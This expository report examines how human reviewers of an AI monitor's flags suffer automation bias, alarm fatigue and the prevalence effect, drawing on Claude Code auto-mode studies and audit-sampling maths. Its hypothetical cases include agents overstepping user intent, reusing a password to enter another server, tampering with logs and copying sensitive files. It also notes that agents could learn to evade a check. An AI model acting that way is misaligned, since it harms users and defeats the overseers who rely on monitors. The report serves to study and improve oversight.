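Experience helps when it lets a person recognise an error. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though they still followed many. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found something similar among 20 professionals who used an AI agent to complete a data-science test from a real hiring process. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of the test. Participants who delegated more finished more of it but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The study had only 20 participants and didn't randomly assign how much they delegated, so it can't prove that delegating caused the invalid solutions.

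In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, none of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. One possible reason is that the experts had no error to find, only a choice between two reasonable options. Another is that the 50 participants, all practitioners in the same field, were too few and too similar to reveal any but a large difference. So the result is weak evidence that expertise makes no difference to judgment calls in general.

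Practice with a system seems to help less than knowledge of the subject. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. This fits their model, since practice with reliable automation mostly gives people more experiences of not checking and coming to no harm. They also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer may not prevent it.

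Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. Gawron describes an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation and then monitored an automated system while doing two manual tasks. Students whose answers suggested more potential for complacency were worse at monitoring the system. But they also did worse at one of the manual tasks, and their questionnaire scores were strongly correlated with measures of boredom and everyday absent-mindedness. The questionnaire may partly have identified people who find it hard to concentrate on anything.

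Warnings that a system can be wrong often don't work. The students in Skitka and colleagues' study knew that their aid was imperfect and still followed its wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. But even if training can't prevent the bias entirely, some training does reduce under-checking, which the bias partly depends on.

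During training, Bahner and colleagues told some participants that a diagnostic aid could make mistakes, and let others see it give wrong diagnoses. When everyone later worked with an aid that was nearly always right, those who had seen it fail opened significantly more of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses, though still not all of them. Both groups knew that errors were possible, so the difference must have come from having seen some.

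## How do false alarms and rare true alarms change what reviewers do?

Bahner and colleagues' participants checked an aid more carefully after they had seen it fail. People who review flags see their monitor fail constantly, since most flags are false alarms, but false alarms usually make people respond less to later ones. People also miss more real targets when targets are rare. It is less certain whether false alarms make people trust a monitor less when it raises no flag, but one careful experiment found that they do.

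### Why a good detector still raises mostly false alarms

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) described the problem for automated warnings in general. If a danger is rare, even a very sensitive detector with a strict threshold will have low precision, and operators will often respond to its warnings slowly or not at all.

Ruth's monitor flags only 1.4% of harmless transcripts, but there are so many of them that nine in ten of its flags are false. For half its flags to be right, the monitor would have to cut its false alarms from 144 a week to 16 while still catching the same 16 harmful transcripts. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would probably miss some of the harmful transcripts it now catches, so a company that fears misses will accept many false alarms.

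### Answering some alarms and not others

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss and colleagues studied the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a source that has often been wrong. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest answered all or none. Bliss (1993) also reported in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task only modestly changed response rates.

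Matching is a poor strategy if all the alarms look alike. Suppose finding a harmful transcript is worth B to Ruth, reading a flagged one takes effort worth c, and a share p of the flags is right. She then gains pB − c on average from each flag she reads. She should read every flag if that is positive and none if it is negative. With p at 10%, she should read them all if B is more than ten times c.

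Ruth's queue has already been through a second filter, so 14 of its 40 cases are harmful. If she opened the same share of cases, choosing 14 at random, she would find about 5 of the harmful ones, and the whole pipeline's catch rate would fall from 70% to about 25%. She would do better if the summaries helped her pick the cases more likely to be harmful.

False alarms can also cancel the benefit of a warning. In the first of two driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), an early warning that was only 80% reliable still helped people detect road hazards about 400 milliseconds sooner. In the second experiment, the errors included false alarms, and the warnings didn't help at any level of reliability. The two experiments also differed in how often hazards appeared, so false alarms may not be the whole explanation.

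### Alarms in hospitals and security teams

Hospital staff use the broader term alarm fatigue when people respond more slowly, less strongly or not at all after many alarms that needed no action. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, by a colleague of Drew's, puts the total at more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 beds in a month, or over 1,000 per bed per day. Nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false, according to *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*.

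That average covers alarms that differed widely in accuracy. Alarms for ventricular fibrillation, which is quickly fatal, were right 68.7% of the time, while those for one kind of slow heartbeat were right only 3.3% of the time. A nurse who assumed every alarm had an 11% chance of being right would badly underreact to alarms for ventricular fibrillation. Reviewers could likewise underreact to a monitor's flags about passwords if those flags were usually right but most of its others were wrong.

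Drew and colleagues measured the alarms but not how nurses responded to them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies of how alerts affected staff and their work. The effects were mostly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse.

Clinicians also reject most drug warnings. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. They studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. The software showed the clinicians about 1.3 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician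 accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, do work much like Ruth's. In a survey for the security company Illumio, 67% of teams received more than 2,000 alerts a day on average, and teams spent 14.1 hours a week chasing false ones, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025). Vectra AI's *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity* reports 2,992 alerts a day in 2026, with 63% unaddressed. Both companies sell security products and benefit from alarming numbers. The figures also don't show how many of the ignored alerts were real attacks, or whether analysts ignored them because of exhaustion, lack of time or good judgment.

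### Three reasons to dismiss a flag

The reason matters because the remedies differ. One possibility is **overload**, where people get more alerts than they can assess properly. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit accepted reminders at a 30% lower rate. Clinicians who saw more patients, or had more visits, were no less likely to accept them. The number of alerts per visit seems to have mattered more than the total amount of work. But the study compared different clinicians, so some other difference between them could explain the result. If overload is the problem, a company can hire more reviewers or send each of them fewer flags.

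People may also stop reading a kind of alert because earlier alerts of that kind never mattered. We can call this **learned irrelevance**. The evidence that exposure alone causes it is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients that probably became less relevant as patients got vaccinated elsewhere. But they also cite a trial of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for research, where the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to settle the question, and the clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have responded to the new reminders out of existing habits.

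Repetition was more clearly associated with dismissal. Acceptance was 10% lower for every additional five percentage points in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats about the same patient in the same year. Clinicians overrode repeats of a reminder 88% of the time if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58%.

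Ignoring repeated alerts is sometimes sensible. A doctor who has already decided that two drugs are safe together for a patient learns little from a second warning. It becomes dangerous when the situation changes but the alert looks the same. Suppose the monitor flags the backup agent every night for using the same password, and Ruth stops opening the case after the tenth night. On the twentieth night, the agent uses the password to enter a different server. Grouping the repeated flags into one case and highlighting anything that had changed would be better than telling Ruth to pay more attention, which probably wouldn't help for long.

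The third reason is **rational discounting**, in which people correctly judge that an alert is probably false and not worth the time. If one flag in a hundred is right and the harm would be trivial, Ruth should dismiss most of them. Training her to take flags more seriously would waste her time. The company should instead make the monitor more precise, or show how likely each flag is to be right and how serious the harm would be. In a hospital study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff removed irrelevant alerts. That fits discounting, though relief from overload could also explain it.

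According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), most studies find that people make too little use of an alarm system's advice. As a result, the person and the system together are often worse at telling real problems from false alarms than the system would be alone.

A company could find out which reason applies. If Ruth opens a larger share of flags when she gets half as many of the same quality, she was overloaded. If she keeps dismissing a category after learning that the monitor has become much better at it, habit is the more likely cause. If she opens flags in proportion to their likely harm, and adjusts when the monitor's precision changes, she is discounting flags sensibly.

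Asking reviewers how tired they feel would be less informative, because a team that ignored every flag could report no fatigue. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, one participant reported no fatigue from the record system's alerts because staff found them ineffective and didn't rely on them.

### Missing what rarely appears

Even people who search carefully miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this prevalence effect in 2005 by having people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

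This could happen because people become worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in how much evidence people demanded, but no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from everything else. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the published results may exaggerate the effect.

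Demanding more evidence is reasonable up to a point. If a share p of cases are targets, a searcher who wants to make as few errors as possible should report one only when the evidence favours it by more than

(1 − p)/p to 1.

The ratio of non-targets to targets is 1 to 1 when half the cases are targets and 99 to 1 when 1% are. Suppose the evidence for a target follows a bell curve, and targets score three standard deviations higher on average than other cases. An ideal searcher would then miss 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and 51% at 1%. These figures assume that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the ideal searcher should demand no more evidence at 1% prevalence than in the 50% case above, and would again miss 7% of targets.

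In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening work over nine months. About 1% of cases there then had cancer. The expert radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The second session took place in a laboratory and the radiologists knew it was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But they presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought a real patient depended on them. Caruso and colleagues also found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, who were radiologists or airport security officers.

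The prevalence effect depends on how common harm is among the cases a reviewer reads. In Ruth's filtered queue, 35% of cases are harmful, so the effect should be mild. It should be much worse for someone who reads unflagged transcripts, of which one in 2,460 is harmful. If that reader missed 30% of harmful transcripts, 3,000 apparently clean checks would put an upper bound of about 0.14% on the harmful share, instead of 0.1%. The 30% figure comes from people searching images, and nobody knows whether it holds for long transcripts.

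Reviewers may miss rare kinds of harm even in a queue full of real cases. Players of a baggage-screening game who had 78 illegal items to look for found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If nearly all of Ruth's true flags involve passwords, she might overlook an agent that tampers with its own logs, even with the transcript open in front of her.

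The shift may be smaller for reviewers of AI transcripts, because they seldom learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got feedback after each case, presumably because it showed them how rare targets were. When people sort ambiguous items into categories without feedback, rarity can even have the opposite effect, and they start to include items they would previously have left out. Deciding whether an agent exceeded its instructions is partly that kind of sorting, so Ruth might begin to escalate trivial cases as serious ones became rarer.

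### Can people dismiss flags and still trust silence?

If Ruth came to dismiss flags and still treated every unflagged case as safe, she would have no chance to catch harm in either group. But Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms can also reduce trust that unflagged cases are safe (*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 technical report published as an article in 2007).

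Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge left its safe range on 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught every failure but raised 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's aid never raised a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the third and fourth groups which kind of error to expect.

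The aid with false alarms produced a clear cry-wolf effect. Students took 1.7 seconds to respond to its true alarms, compared with 0.4 seconds for the perfect aid. They also controlled the target much worse while it was silent than students with the perfect aid did. This suggests that they kept checking the gauge during silence, even though they didn't need to because the aid never missed a failure. Students whose aid missed failures also checked more during silence, but they responded to its few alarms as fast as to the perfect aid's.

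Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people may come to see the whole system as unreliable. If that applied to Ruth, many false flags would make her more suspicious of unflagged transcripts. But her suspicion would be less likely to change what she does. The students could check the gauge with a glance, and they saw from a coloured flash after every trial whether they had been right. Ruth would have to read a long transcript, would probably find nothing, and would rarely learn of a miss.

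Experiments on searching for rare cancers with a computer aid show that people trust the aid when it flags nothing. In *The message matters* (2024), people missed more cancers when the aid advised against recalling the patient than when it advised recall. People often also trust such aids' flags. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), participants raised more false alarms when the aid gave a wrong cue than when it gave none.

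*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both habits in the same people. Four radiologists each read mammograms from 220 women after a first reader had marked anything suspicious. The first reader was an AI about half the time and another radiologist otherwise. The table combines results for both kinds of first reader and counts each breast separately.

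| First reader's result | Number | What the second readers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False flag | 394 | Dismissed 193 (49%) |
| True flag | 316 | Dismissed 13 (4%) |
| Missed cancer | 52 | Failed to find 32 (62%) |

The second readers dismissed about half the false flags and also missed most of the cancers that the first reader had missed. This is only limited evidence that they were ignoring flags or were misled when a flag was missing. They dismissed false flags twelve times as often as true ones, so they were judging the images and not just ignoring flags. The first reader had already missed the cancers they missed, and many were probably hard for anyone to see. To show that the missing flag misled them, the researchers would have needed the same radiologists to read those images without any first reading. Flags were also right 45% of the time, partly because the researchers had deliberately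 included many cancers. The radiologists therefore had less reason to dismiss flags than people who review a typical monitor's flags.

All 13 dismissed true flags came from the AI. Sossavi and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis of a Swedish screening trial, in which radiologists discussing whether to recall a patient gave less weight to the AI's flags than to a colleague's.

So there is good evidence that people discount flags and some evidence that they trust a monitor's silence, but no study here shows that many false alarms lead to both in the same person. Triage can make people rely on an AI monitor's silence whatever they believe about it. Ruth's queue contains only flagged transcripts. If false alarms made her doubt the monitor altogether, she might close flags faster, but the 9,840 unflagged transcripts would stay unread. People can also trust silence when there are no false alarms,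 as Anthropic's staff did when they went eleven months without noticing that the classifiers on its contractor platforms were off.

A company could test this by letting reviewers open any unflagged transcript and paying them for the time. If they opened more unflagged transcripts in the weeks after a burst of false alarms, they would be behaving like Dixon and colleagues' students. The most worrying result for oversight would be if they opened fewer flagged transcripts and no more unflagged ones.

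## When is deferring to the monitor the better choice?

Deferring to a monitor makes sense when the reviewer would rarely notice its errors, or when those errors matter too little to justify the time spent looking for them. The best evidence on how people compare with an automated check is a study Anthropic published in August 2026. It concerns people who, unlike Ruth, approve a coding agent's commands one at a time, but it measured how much human review added to an AI check.

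### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model makes those decisions. This model is a kind of AI monitor, but it judges each action before it happens, while Ruth's monitor reads whole transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

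The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat.

That decline fits the complacency experiments, in which people checked less while a system kept being right. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Unless the vendor randomized when each tester saw the command, those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

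The test environment could have affected the results in either direction. The testers had no project of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, but people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The commands were also blatant, and both the testers and the check would probably have caught fewer subtle ones.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it reports how many dangerous commands each side blocked but not how many harmless ones, so a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly fills this gap. In March 2026, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the everyday work of Anthropic's staff. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to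 30%, which is compatible with the 11% in the August study.

The testers never saw the check's verdict, so they can't have been deferring to it, and the study shows only inattentive approval. The trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, in which a coin flip chose the agent's advice, measured how far people followed an AI, but that AI was the agent doing the work, not a monitor. To measure deference to the check, researchers would have to tell some testers that the check had already approved the dangerous command. Those testers might well block it less than 13.6% of the time.

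Anthropic also notes that users approve 97% of permission requests in real work, and suggests that many approve them by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence of that, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9%. The planted commands are much better evidence because the right answer was known.

### What people added to the check

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

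| | Check blocked | Check allowed | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| People approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| All | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had stopped every command that either the person or the monitor blocked, it would have caught 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Even that gain assumes people would have looked as carefully if they had known about the check.

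People caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. If people's errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large less than 1% of the time. Some commands were probably hard for both people and the check to recognise as dangerous.

If a is the check's catch rate and d is the share of its misses that people notice, the two together catch

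a + (1 − a)d.

This formula doesn't include people's average accuracy. A reviewer who blocks half of all dangerous commands adds nothing if the check also blocks every one of them. Another reviewer who blocks only 6%, all of which the check misses, raises the catch rate from 89% to 95%. A company that chose reviewers by average accuracy would pick the first one.

Reviewers are more likely to notice what a monitor misses if they have information that the monitor lacks. When Anthropic's engineers examined the check's misses in March, they found that most occurred because it had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy up some proposed code changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. The check has to infer this intent, which the user already knows.

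The testers in the August study probably had little chance to use this advantage, because they weren't working on their own projects. Users who pay attention to their own work can do better. Some of the 52 overstepping actions are in Anthropic's collection because an employee refused them.

Users can also supply the missing information in advance. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the permission checks in three coding agents on actions that went beyond the user's instructions. The checks worked better with an explicit account of what the agent was allowed to touch. A user could write that account once, which takes much less attention than judging every command.

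Ruth starts from the monitor's summary, so she is likely to miss the same things the monitor missed. If the summary misstates the ticket in the backup case, rereading it won't help her. If she asks the team that owns the storage server whether it agreed to the access, she gets evidence the monitor never had.

### When a check pays

Checking a verdict is worthwhile when

w × d × L > C,

where w is the chance that the verdict is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer would notice, L is the loss that noticing would avoid, and C is the cost of checking.

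Suppose Ruth needs 20 minutes to read a transcript, and an error that slips through takes ten hours (600 minutes) to fix. An audit has found that 1% of the monitor's summaries of password cases are wrong, and Ruth would notice 80% of those errors. Reading a password case then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 600 = 4.8 minutes of repair work, less than the 20 minutes it takes, so she should accept the summary. For cases about false test reports, suppose 15% of the summaries are wrong and she would notice half of the errors. Reading one of those saves an average of 45 minutes, so she should read it.

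If Ruth would notice only 20% of the errors in the test reports, reading one would save 18 minutes, which is less time than the reading takes. Deferring would then be the better use of her time, but the company would still be accepting summaries that are wrong 15% of the time. It would need a better monitor or a reviewer who understood test reports.

The rule treats each case on its own. If Ruth sometimes overturns correct verdicts, the company should subtract the harm those mistakes do from the benefit of checking. The company can also learn from a check how often the monitor is wrong, which may be more useful than correcting that one case.

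Here is the same calculation for Claude Code, using the catch rates from the August study. The other numbers are invented. One request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a typical user glances at each request for five seconds. A careful user spends two minutes on each and notices 60% of the dangerous commands that the check missed. In the last row, the careful user reads only changes to production systems, which customers depend on, where one request in 50 is dangerous.

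| Who looks, and at what | Requests read per danger caught | Time per danger caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical user, all requests, no automated check | 7,400 | 10 hours |
| Typical user, everything the check allowed | 175,000 | 240 hours |
| Careful user, everything the check allowed | 15,000 | 500 hours |
| Careful user, production changes the check allowed | 750 | 25 hours |

Quickly glancing at everything the check has allowed would be worthwhile only if the average dangerous command did more harm than losing 240 hours of work. Reading everything carefully would be even less worthwhile, because nearly all of it is harmless. Carefully reading the production changes takes 25 hours for each danger caught, and losing a customer database could easily do more harm than losing that much time.

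### How long to look, and what happens if the error rate is wrong

The rule above assumes that Ruth either checks a case or doesn't. Lijo modelled someone who also chooses how long to check an AI's draft. Let q be the share of drafts with a defect and κ the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. Fixing a defect now takes R minutes, and dealing with it later takes c minutes. In the first minute of checking, the chance of finding a defect is about q/κ, and finding one saves c − R minutes. That first minute is worth spending only if q is above

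q† = κ/(c − R).

If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%, the same figure as in the earlier discussion of sample sizes.

When q is above the threshold, the best checking time is κ ln(q/q†). This is about nine minutes per draft at a 5% error rate and less than one minute at 1%. Someone who follows this rule lets defects through in 0.85% of drafts, whatever the original error rate, because they check less as the drafts improve. A better AI therefore saves time but doesn't make the finished work more reliable until its error rate falls below the threshold.

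Following the rule requires knowing the error rate. In the same example, when drafts are wrong often enough, someone who believes the error rate is a tenth of the true rate saves about 12 minutes per draft on checking but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed defects are counted. Someone who overestimates it tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. A company that is unsure how often its monitor is wrong should therefore lean towards checking too much.

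Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers, so the results aren't direct evidence about people. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked briefs that contained nine figures from company accounts. Under its instructions, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error lost ten hours, so a full check saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs had an error. With a known error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three quarters of the briefs. At 10% and above, it checked every figure.

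Lijo then had it review briefs, 30% of which had an error, but told it the rate was 3%. In 29 of 40 reviews it checked nothing, and 22.5% of the final briefs had a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Telling it to treat the stated track record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified but still checked nothing.

A company could make the same mistake with human reviewers. If its estimate of a monitor's error rate is out of date or comes only from easy cases, reviewers who follow the rule will defer when they shouldn't. Warning them that the estimate may be wrong is unlikely to be enough if they have no better one.

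### Replacing human approval or supporting it

Since August, Anthropic has made auto mode the default for more and more of its users. Its main argument is that the realistic alternative is often no review. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all such requests. For users like these, switching to auto mode adds a check.

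Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with testers because users chose their own mode and the percentages don't account for how often each kind of session was flagged. For example, if the systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions, serious harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.072% of auto sessions compared with 0.063% of manual ones.

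In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) start from the same inattention but argue that the design of today's agents causes much of it. Users must answer one request after another while doing their own work. To judge a request properly, they must keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and their possible consequences, and current interfaces give them little help with this. The authors also write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of automation erodes the skills that people need to oversee it.

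Mitchell and colleagues want developers to redesign agents around the people who oversee them. An agent could finish a unit of work before presenting all of it for review, or ask users for their own view before showing its recommendation. Developers could set limits on what an agent may do without asking, so that the remaining requests are rare and important. They also propose changes for employers, including training, rotation and planted errors.

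Other research supports their complaint about permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that gave users too little information, typically because they showed the command but not its effect on the users' files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most requests in products on the market show only a raw command on a single line, the least informative format.

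People seem to give more thought to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. This gap doesn't prove that they review plans better, since plans may be easier to judge or more often wrong. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers do much of their oversight before the agent acts, by revising plans with it and steering it away from likely problems.

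The August study tested people with ordinary permission requests, so it can't show that a better design would fail. But Mitchell and colleagues present no experiment in which redesigned requests bring people close to the check's 89%. They also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

A redesign would have to help people notice more of what the check misses, but it wouldn't have to make them better than the check. People caught 5% of those misses in the August study, and would have to catch about 55% to raise the combined catch rate to 95%. Batches and clearer descriptions might help most where the check misreads the user's wishes, since users are the best judges of those, but nobody seems to have tested this.

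Both sides could accept a system that automates only routine approvals. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies, for anything that doesn't require human judgment. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a system that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. It approved routine actions automatically, about 90% of the time, and sent anything sensitive to a person.

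They still disagree about what happens to people who no longer review routine actions. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that operators lose skill and awareness as automation takes over, and so are least prepared when they have to step in. This can happen in Claude Code, which goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user must then judge an agent that is already in trouble, perhaps after hours of not watching it.

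The evidence for lost skill is weaker than the evidence for inattention. The fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, so it looks more like fatigue or habit than lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on studies of other uses of AI, including early results on brain activity in people who wrote essays with it. They also discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up.

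They also worry about training. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of good work, tired users will reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make the next round of oversight worse. Automatic approval wouldn't necessarily solve this, because an agent trained on the check's approvals could get better at doing things the check fails to notice.

### Where a person should still look

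Anthropic's announcement of the new default still recommends that users themselves review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. In its March post, Anthropic described auto mode as no substitute for careful human review of such changes. The product's documentation page, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Users can also write rules that make the software ask about particular actions in every mode, so a company could keep permission requests for production changes and leave the rest to the check.

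The decision rule also recommends this, but only for reviewers who would notice a problem. The 60% in the last row of the Claude Code table was an assumption, and in the August study people caught only about 17% of blatantly dangerous commands, even early in a session. Switching to manual mode for an important change brings the requests back, but users must still work out what each command would do.

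Being a careful person may not be enough either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers reported their own habits. People who delegate more may also hear about more incidents, so the survey doesn't show that awareness makes anyone careless, but it does suggest that a company shouldn't count on awareness to make people check.

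Prompts could instead help users decide where to look. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, suggests showing whether an action can be undone, which would give users a rough idea of L, the loss at stake. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. Users can check an action less if it is easy to undo, even if the monitor is often wrong about it.

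This choice is harder for companies that monitor their own agents. A transcript takes far longer to read than a command, and a reviewer like Ruth knows less than a user about what the agent was supposed to do, so deferring on an ordinary case is more attractive. But if the harm were an agent copying its company's most sensitive files, L could be thousands of times larger than for a failed backup, and reading the transcript could be worthwhile even if the monitor were wrong about only one such case in 10,000.

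## Which cases should be audited, and how many?

To decide sensibly when to defer, Ruth needs to know how often the monitor is wrong on each kind of case. She can't learn this from her queue of filtered flags, so the company needs an audit sample that also covers the cases nobody reads. The company should sample most heavily where misses are likely, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Almost every way of doing this depends on auditors who can recognise errors.

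### Four groups of transcripts

Over ten weeks, Ruth's company produces 100,000 transcripts. Suppose it treats scores from 50 to 69 as near the monitor's threshold of 70 and divides the transcripts into four groups, called strata. The numbers are invented, and the company would not know those in the "truly harmful" column.

| Group | Transcripts | Truly harmful | Audit reads | Harmful cases found | Each one counts as |
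| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged and read | 400 | 140 | 400 | 140 | 1 |
| Flagged but filtered out | 1,200 | 20 | 300 | 5 | 4 |
| Unflagged, near the threshold | 4,000 | 30 | 800 | 6 | 5 |
| Other unflagged | 94,400 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 94.4 |

A random sample of each group measures something different. A sample of the flags Ruth has read shows what share are truly harmful, and a sample of the discarded flags shows how much harm the second filter misses. The sample near the threshold shows the effect of lowering it to 50, which here would catch about 30 more harmful transcripts but add 4,000 flags. The sample of low scores can reveal harm that the monitor rated as unsuspicious.

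The audit finds 151 harmful transcripts, 140 of them in Ruth's queue. Dividing one by the other gives a catch rate of 93% for the whole pipeline, but verification bias inflates that figure, so the company must scale each group up to its full size. The auditors read a quarter of the discarded flags, so each harmful one they find counts as four. The weighted total is

140 + 5 × 4 + 6 × 5 + 0 = 190,

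which gives a catch rate of 140/190, or 74%, for the pipeline and 160/190, or 84%, for the monitor alone. The true rates are 70% and 80%.

The last row is the weak point. A sample of 1,000 low-scoring transcripts has a 90% chance of containing nothing harmful. By the rule of three, finding nothing is still consistent with up to 283 misses in the group, which would make the pipeline's catch rate only 30%. Finding one harmful transcript in the sample would have lowered the estimate from 74% to 49%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a sample containing just two defects, where missing one changes the estimated catch rate by 50 percentage points.

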